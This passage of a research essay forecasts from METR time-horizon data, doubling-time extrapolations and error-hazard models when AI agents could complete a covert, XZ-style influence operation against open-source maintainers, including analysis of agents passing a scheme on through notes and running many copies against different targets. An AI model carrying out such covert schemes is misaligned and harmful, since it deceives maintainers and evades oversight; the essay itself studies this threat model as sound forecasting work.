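On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with a new task set. It includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement and tasks that would take people far longer than any in Time Horizon 1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that frontier models can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

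If the working-week figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline figures, it matches the 40 hours assumed for the longest indivisible piece of the XZ operation. An agent with that horizon would have an even chance of completing a piece of that length, provided the piece resembled METR's tasks and the estimates of how long humans take were right.

The second condition is a weak point. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Cost is surely part of the reason. Timing four professionals on a 40-hour task takes a month of paid work, and some of their attempts may fail and give no usable time.

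### How errors in human times affect a crossing date

The METR note on modelling assumptions estimates how inaccurate the human times are. On tasks with both an expert's estimate and real timings, 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. For a single timed attempt, the factor was about three. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so the best agents get credit for longer tasks than they completed. Correcting for this might lower the frontier horizons of early 2026 by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

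Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, but someone who gave up after six hours would probably have needed longer than someone who finished in four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

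Such errors have less effect on a crossing date than their size suggests. If every human time is too long by a factor *k*, every horizon is too long by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same and the crossing date moves by log₂(*k*) doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error moves the date by a little over four months. At that rate, the two extreme readings for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 and 270 hours, are only about sixteen months apart. ErnestScribbler's results are consistent with this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

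An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the doubling time. The overestimate of how long the longest tasks take people is an error of this kind. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 5.3 doublings. If the tasks listed at 40 hours really take people 20, agents made only 4.3 doublings over the same period, and a doubling time that looks like 3.6 months is really about 4.4.

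There may also be a bias in the other direction. If METR's most skilled people tend to take on its hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the missing data.

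## Extending the trend to months and years

A crossing date depends on the present time horizon, the length of the target task and the doubling time. Each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, so the number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon)

The table starts from a task horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, which is Faisal's figure for the best agents of November 2026. One column assumes that the current doubling time of 3.6 months continues. The other uses seven months, the doubling time METR first reported in 2025, to show what happens if growth slows to that earlier pace.

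| Target | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| XZ operation, low estimate | 600 | 3.9 | 14 months | 27 months |
| One work-year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| XZ operation, high estimate | 3,000 | 6.2 | 22 months | 44 months |
| Three work-years | 6,000 | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |

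Counting from late November 2026, agents' task horizons would reach a work-month in July 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2028 at the slower one. They would reach a work-year in July 2028 and March 2030, respectively. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, find that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, which would put a work-year two years away. They call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast, and the dates in this table are extrapolations too.

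The wait grows with the logarithm of the target length, so going from one work-year to three adds only six months at the faster rate. The doubling time matters more than the target length because it multiplies the whole wait.

A shortfall in ability converts into months of delay through the same logarithm as an error in the human times. If agents' horizon for some kind of work is shorter than their measured horizon by a factor *f*, reaching any target takes log₂(*f*) more doublings. A factor of 10 adds 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower, and a factor of 100 adds 6.6 doublings, or 24 and 47 months. The same conversion applies to reliability. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, so if that ratio holds, a scheme that needs an 80% chance of success becomes feasible about a year later, at the faster rate, than one that needs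 a 50% chance. These estimates assume that *f* stays constant, and the delay is shorter if agents are catching up on the kind of work in question.

### Curves that fit the past equally well

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested that assumption with a method from educational testing. The method estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, with AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. Moss modeled the growth of ability over time with four curves: a straight line, which means a constant doubling time; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve, which levels off. All four fit the Time Horizon 1.1 results about equally well but produce very different forecasts. The table gives the mean crossing dates for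 50% success, with 95% credible intervals.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The S-curve almost never reaches even one month. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

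A month in this table seems to mean about 720 round-the-clock hours rather than 167 working hours. With a threshold of 167 hours, Moss's straight line, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, would imply a horizon of about 40 minutes in November 2025, when Opus 4.5's measured horizon was around five hours. With 720 hours, the line implies three hours for November 2025 and about 20 for November 2026. Agents have apparently reached 40 hours, which is twice the November 2026 figure but still within the line's interval. So the growth since February slightly favours the accelerating curves but does not rule out the straight line.

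A METR researcher replied to Moss that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still fit about equally well, although none of them follows the visible kink in 2024. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about whether such a date exists.

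Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was already slowing. In February, they fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that it had passed its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. A standard S-curve levels off at twice its height at that point. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, so if the horizon itself had been following such a curve, it could never have gone much above ten. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was too uncertain to show whether the horizon had passed that limit, but a working week is far above it. An S-curve with a much later inflection point is still possible, since its early part looks just like an exponential.

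Even a small, steady change in the doubling time makes a large difference over several doublings. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, with each later doubling 10% shorter or 10% longer than the one before.

| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
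| One work-year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Three work-years | 19 months | 26 months | 36 months |

The bend hardly changes the date for a work-month, but it moves the date for three work-years by about a year and a half. In the accelerating case, the infinite series of doublings takes only 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2029. According to METR's note on the method's limitations, an AI that could do anything a person can would have no longest task, so the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially. Nobody knows when that would start. In the model that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, uses to predict automated coding, changing only the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

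Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects to describing any of this as exponential growth in capability. No measure of AI has a unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming, and a small step on a benchmark can be a huge step in ability. The objection applies only partly to a crossing date, because hours of human work are a real quantity and one can ask when agents will reach a given number. But it does remove one reason to trust the straight line. A trend that is straight on a logarithmic scale of hours is curved on other reasonable scales, and there is no obvious reason why progress should be steady on that one.

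### Tasks longer than a day

Steady growth in ability gives a steady doubling time only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. This roughly holds for METR's tasks above half an hour, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the set's 30-hour limit should follow the same pattern. They sketch a hypothetical curve that changes slope after a day and point out that the usual straight-line analysis would not detect the change.

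Their reanalysis also shows why such a change could stay hidden. It scores each AI system's general ability at the tasks without converting difficulty into hours. Rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model do. METR may therefore be measuring general software ability and only labelling it in hours. This causes no problem as long as difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Beyond the range where that holds, ability could keep rising steadily while the true horizon jumps or stalls.

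If difficulty stayed flat between 40 and 600 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the 3.9 doublings in that range would add almost no wait. Agents would be ready for an operation on the scale of the low XZ estimate almost as soon as they could handle a task that takes a working week. If each doubling beyond 40 hours instead added twice as much difficulty as earlier doublings did, every wait in the first table would double.

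Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch, which is that longer projects are easier to divide. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a month of work is easier to split, and people nearly always break up projects that take years. Very few long projects are single, indivisible tasks like fixing one bug. The task horizon is one doubling away from 80 hours. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do tasks of that length could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers and keeping records for the rest.

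Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from an overall picture that no list of assignments conveys. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that picture might itself take two months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to two work-months takes about three doublings, or 11 months at the current rate, while reaching six work-months would take nearly 17. Splitting up the work would therefore bring forward the date when agents could do such a project by about half a year, but the project's length would still matter.

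One of Cotra's colleagues proposed replacing a single person's working time with the calendar time a large team would need. This would correct for work that can be divided among many people, but it works poorly for covert influence. A large team would have needed about as long as Jia Tan did to gain Lasse Collin's trust, so the measure would count years of waiting as difficulty.

### Computing power and the speed-up since 2024

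The case for a slowdown depends on why growth recently sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a blog post about METR's January update, notes that computing power for AI had historically grown three to four times a year, and horizons had grown at about the same rate until they began growing about tenfold a year. The post's main explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning had used only a small share of the computing power for training, so developers could expand it greatly at little extra cost. Once it takes up a large share, the computing power it uses can grow no faster than the total. The post predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027 and that doubling times will return to seven months. It also describes a longer-term limit, because continuing to expand computing power at the present rate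 after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, before counting any help from AI. The trend in horizons has not slowed so far. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, almost the same as the 3.5 months in the January post. A slowdown in 2027 would still delay most of the crossing dates. If horizons kept growing at the current rate until they reached a work-month, then went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach a work-year in about 32 months in total, in the summer of 2029 instead of July 2028.

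Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers quickly in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. The seven-month column may therefore be the better guide for work such as winning a maintainer's confidence, even if the 3.6-month trend in software never slows.

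### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also shorten the doubling time by doing more of the research that improves AI. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of interviews and access to internal data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR mainly concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or three times the earlier one. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

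The main public measurement is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

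Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR saw the redacted evidence, so the redactions are no reason to dismiss the conclusion, but the published evidence for the estimate is mainly one index.

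dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that the index also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the previous rate. A jump brings every crossing date forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. AI research assistance speeds up only the algorithmic part, so that part must go more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress rises with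 the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put the figure as high as twelve, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

If better models keep multiplying research labour, progress will keep accelerating. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about extrapolating that far. He thinks a twofold speed-up from labour refutes the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large gain. But he also thinks the shortage could still limit progress later, and that some algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs.

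The 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever acceleration had reached METR's tests by November, so halving it because of the Anthropic findings would count the same speed-up twice. But a further doubling of the pace would cut the doubling time to 1.8 months and put a task horizon of one work-year ten months away, in the autumn of 2027.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The original time-horizon paper extrapolated its trend to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in early 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from then on, they would have reached about eight hours in November 2026. They were actually about 40 hours, and at the current rate they will reach one month in mid-2027.

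Faster forecasts from the same year overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a measured horizon of 2.3 hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagined AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded its numerical predictions and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

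In January, Cotra's median prediction for the task horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher because growth seemed to have sped up. Within weeks, METR had tested Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra had raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

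The November figure of about 40 hours is near the top of her original range and well below the revised guess. Getting from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current rate, and only about one month of the year was left. The comparison may be unfair, because her revision concerned tasks like those in METR's old set, and the new set includes more work that calls for judgement. The error in her January median looks smaller in calendar time, since going from 24 hours to 40 takes 0.7 doublings, or less than three months.

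Forecasts of how useful agents would be at a given horizon have done worse. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that AI companies' research would go about twice as fast once models had horizons of around six months. METR found roughly that speed-up at Anthropic when the best measured horizon was about a week, some 25 times shorter. Unreleased models may explain part of the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates of the horizon needed for slow influence-seeking could be too long for the same reason. If one were 25 times too long, agents would reach the horizon they actually need nearly 17 months earlier than predicted, at the current doubling time.

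### Forecasts as of late 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved with this evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He made that cut as a judgement after seeing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. If the doubling time stays at four months, the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

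By August the group had come to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies over forecasting from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two weaknesses of time-horizon forecasts: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace an exponential. Both weaknesses apply at least as much to forecasts of slow influence-seeking, and nobody has a measure of partial success at it, comparable to programmer speedup, to extrapolate instead.

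Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their new milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They calculate that the current speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July the scenario's measurable predictions were running late.

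If they are right, the constant doubling time in the first table will soon be out of date. To replace a company's researchers, agents must be able to do projects that take people months or years, so agents would reach a work-year in AI research well before July 2028. The July 2028 date depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. If the doubling time instead stayed at seven months, agents would not reach a work-year until March 2030.

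## How errors compound over a long task

The crossing dates so far are based on the 50% time horizon. But a covert scheme may be many times longer than an agent's horizon, or it may consist of short acts that must each succeed almost every time. In either case, the agent's chance of success depends on how its errors accumulate over the task.

### Small errors and long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

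The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write text one piece at a time). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to make a more hopeful point. If *s* is the required success rate, the number of steps an agent can manage is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

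For a 50% success rate, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable task ten times longer, though it looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps. In general, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon. If a step is one minute of human work, an agent with a 40-hour horizon makes one ruinous error in about 3,460 steps. To have an even chance of completing 2,000 hours of work, it could make only one in about 173,000 steps.

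*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to explain why horizons grow exponentially. Error rates typically fall as a power law in training compute, which developers have increased exponentially. The error rate therefore halves at regular intervals, and the horizon doubles each time it does.

This explanation fits the shape of the trend better than its speed. By one standard estimate that Fogelson and colleagues cite, halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. If compute grows three- to fourfold a year, halving the error would take three to four years, but horizons now double in 3.6 months. Better training methods must account for much of the difference. Agents may also have become better at repairing their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't include.

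### Ord's half-life

A time horizon is a length of human work, not a number of steps. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford carried the step model over to human time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model uses a failure hazard, the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task given no failure so far, and assumes that this hazard is the same in every minute of human task length. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

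S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. It explains why an agent with a one-day horizon can't do two days' work as reliably as one. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

The model also predicts that a task must be much shorter for an agent to do it reliably. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own, which has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 weren't good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

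People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it stayed above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting a subtask that had gone wrong. He also suggested that the slower decline could arise because the data combined people of different abilities, since a mixed group's success rate declines more slowly than any one person's.

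### Evidence for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. He started from a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton wondered whether larger AI models had something comparable, and refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows risk to change over time:

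S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes during the task. At *k* = 1 the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1, in which case an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

Every AI model had a shape below 1. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, while people were at about 0.37. More capable models had a longer scale, but their shape was no closer to the human one. Hamilton concluded that progress had reduced agents' overall error rate without giving them the human tendency to become much less likely to fail as a task goes on. He was cautious about this because scale and shape are hard to estimate separately from so little data. The Weibull curve also fitted no better overall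 than METR's, and each was the better fit for seven models.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. He had expected its shape to be closer to the human value because its 50% horizon was so much better than its 80% horizon, but its scale was close to the human value instead.

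### Why a horizon curve can't settle the question

Ord had already noted in a footnote to his first paper that a set of tasks can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and half of all tasks are hard. It succeeds on 50% of hard one-hour tasks and 93% of easy ones, or about 72% overall. If it kept failing at that overall hourly rate, it would succeed on less than 4% of ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25%, because it still completes half of the easy ones. The agent's failure rate on each type of task stays constant, but the overall success rates make it look more reliable as it goes along, because most hard tasks fail early and those still going are mostly easy.

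In November, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the slope β of METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can reproduce the curve exactly. Zhao also showed that if tasks differ in difficulty but share one Weibull shape *k*, any *k* at or above β can produce the same curve. A curve with a slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because the curves are identical.

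The same holds for Hamilton's curve. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the real shape within tasks is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53.

The curve could also fall for less statistical reasons, and commenters on the LessWrong essay *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* discuss several. Longer tasks may contain more repetition or offer more alternative routes, and every task includes some fixed work, such as understanding the instructions, that makes up a larger share of a short task.

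### What repeated runs show

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and Zhao showed that this can reveal what a single curve hides. Consider two separate runs of a one-hour task and one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard is constant, two fresh hours carry the same risk as two consecutive hours, so the agent should succeed in both short runs as often as it succeeds in the long one. If the hazard rises within a task, the second consecutive hour is more dangerous than a fresh one, and the pair of short runs does better. If it falls, the pair does worse. In symbols, the chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed is

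S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Repeated runs of the same task usually all pass or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was true of 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, while METR's usual model with independent runs would predict about 60%.

Zhao used this kind of agreement to estimate the shape for each model and found no good evidence that the hazard falls. For several of the best models, the estimates suggested that it rises. On METR's original tasks, the 95% intervals for all five frontier models lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard. That comparison used only runs from different batches, because runs that METR launches together might fail together for a shared technical reason. On the newer tasks, three of the five models Zhao could test this way gave the same result.

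This result is fragile. When the analysis includes only the newer tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten frontier models shows a clear rise. The result also depends on assumptions that nobody can check from METR's data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even a correct estimate above 1 could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they go or that the difficulty of tasks increases faster than the time people need to do them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

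If successive agents carry on a scheme from notes, it matters whether the hazard rises or falls as each agent works. Suppose for now that any error ruins the scheme, and that an agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first 40 hours of an 80-hour operation. Two fresh agents that each do half would both succeed 25% of the time. A single agent doing all 80 hours would succeed 35% of the time with a shape of 0.6, where the hazard falls, and 14% of the time with a shape of 1.5, where it rises. Zhao's median estimate of the shape for the newer tasks is about 1.5. Even with perfect notes, handing the work over would therefore hurt if the hazard falls and help if it rises.

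### A 40-hour horizon under three curves

With the right curve, we can predict how often an agent will succeed on a new task of a given length without knowing what happens inside the task. The next table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the level of the best agents in November 2026: Ord's constant hazard, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, and METR's fitted curve with a slope of 0.8.

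| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 600 hours | Success at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 35 minutes | 13 hours | 0.003% | effectively nil |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 3% | 0.07% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.8 | 8 minutes | 7 hours | 10% | 4% |

The curves are set to agree at 40 hours, and the task lengths at which they give 80% success differ by only a factor of two. At 2,000 hours, or one work-year, the constant hazard gives about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of success, while METR's curve gives one in 24. The figures in the last two columns are all extrapolations far beyond METR's longest tasks.

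Estimates for short tasks are just as uncertain. Ord calls the 99% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 99% of the time, "deeply uncertain". Hamilton calculates that telling the curves apart where agents fail only one time in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's set has 228.

This uncertainty affects schemes made up of short acts. For an agent to complete a 40-hour piece of work with 99% reliability, its 50% horizon has to grow 69-fold under a constant hazard, about 310-fold under METR's curve and nearly 1,200-fold under the Weibull curve. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, that takes 22, 30 and 37 months respectively. At the same growth rate, agents would have an even chance of completing a work-year-long task after only 20 months. Splitting a scheme into short pieces therefore doesn't necessarily make it feasible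 sooner if every piece has to succeed.

### If many agents try

A developer may run thousands of copies of an agent, so even a small chance of success for each could add up. With *N* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *s*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^N. An even chance of at least one success at the 2,000-hour task requires about 16 attempts under METR's curve, nearly 1,000 under the Weibull curve, and almost 800 trillion under a constant hazard. Whether running many copies can make up for each copy's unreliability therefore depends almost entirely on the untested part of the curve.

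The attempts would not be independent, though. *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* treats the hazard as the share of subtasks that an agent can't yet do. If a task contains one of those subtasks, every copy of the agent will fail on it. In the extreme case, where an agent either always or never succeeds on a given task, the chance that at least one of a hundred agents succeeds at the same operation would be 4%, the same as for a single agent, compared with 99% if the attempts were fully independent. The high rate of unanimous results in METR's data suggests that attempts are far from fully independent, at least for copies of one model working on one task.

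Copies that try *different* operations avoid part of this problem. If one project's maintainer asks for something the agent can't do, another's may not. Many agents looking for an easy target could therefore achieve more than the same number working on a single hard one. But each failure could alert people to the other operations.

### Agents that read their own mistakes

Controlled experiments can show more directly whether an agent's hazard changes within a task. Sinha and colleagues designed one that required no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words values between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without a reasoning stage before each answer, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B,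 made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the hazard were constant, that would mean about 95% accuracy per step, well below the model's accuracy on the first step.

Accuracy may decline because a longer history is itself confusing, or because a model continues the pattern of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even with a flawless history, and it fell further as they added more errors. Larger models handled length much better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect after a flawless history of 100 turns, but past errors still reduced their accuracy.

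Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains some. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. If agents generally behaved this way, hazards would rise within long tasks, because the first mistake would make later ones more likely.

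Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason this way were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. This may be because their reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed at lists of more than six.

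The experiment shows that self-conditioning can be avoided, but agents in real use may still be prone to it. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failures that another group had annotated on three more realistic tests, and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and the agents are from 2025 or earlier.

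Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that different parts of one job can deteriorate at different rates. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, flag any code it had seen before, and write down how many records it had processed. Over 20 runs, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in flagging repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

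That looks like a rising hazard because the task changed during the run. Some later repeats referred to records 150 or 300 steps back, which could not have happened early on, and the model had many more codes to confuse with one another. For repeats a short distance back, the model was no worse late in the run than early. The ledger is thus a small example of the alternative Zhao raised, in which agents fail more on longer tasks because the work itself gets harder.

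Mittal's broader study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), covered 10,664 trajectories on artificial tasks by nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined by a roughly constant factor per step, as the step model predicts. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of decline in 6,000 trials with five models, though how far the models got varied widely between kinds of task.

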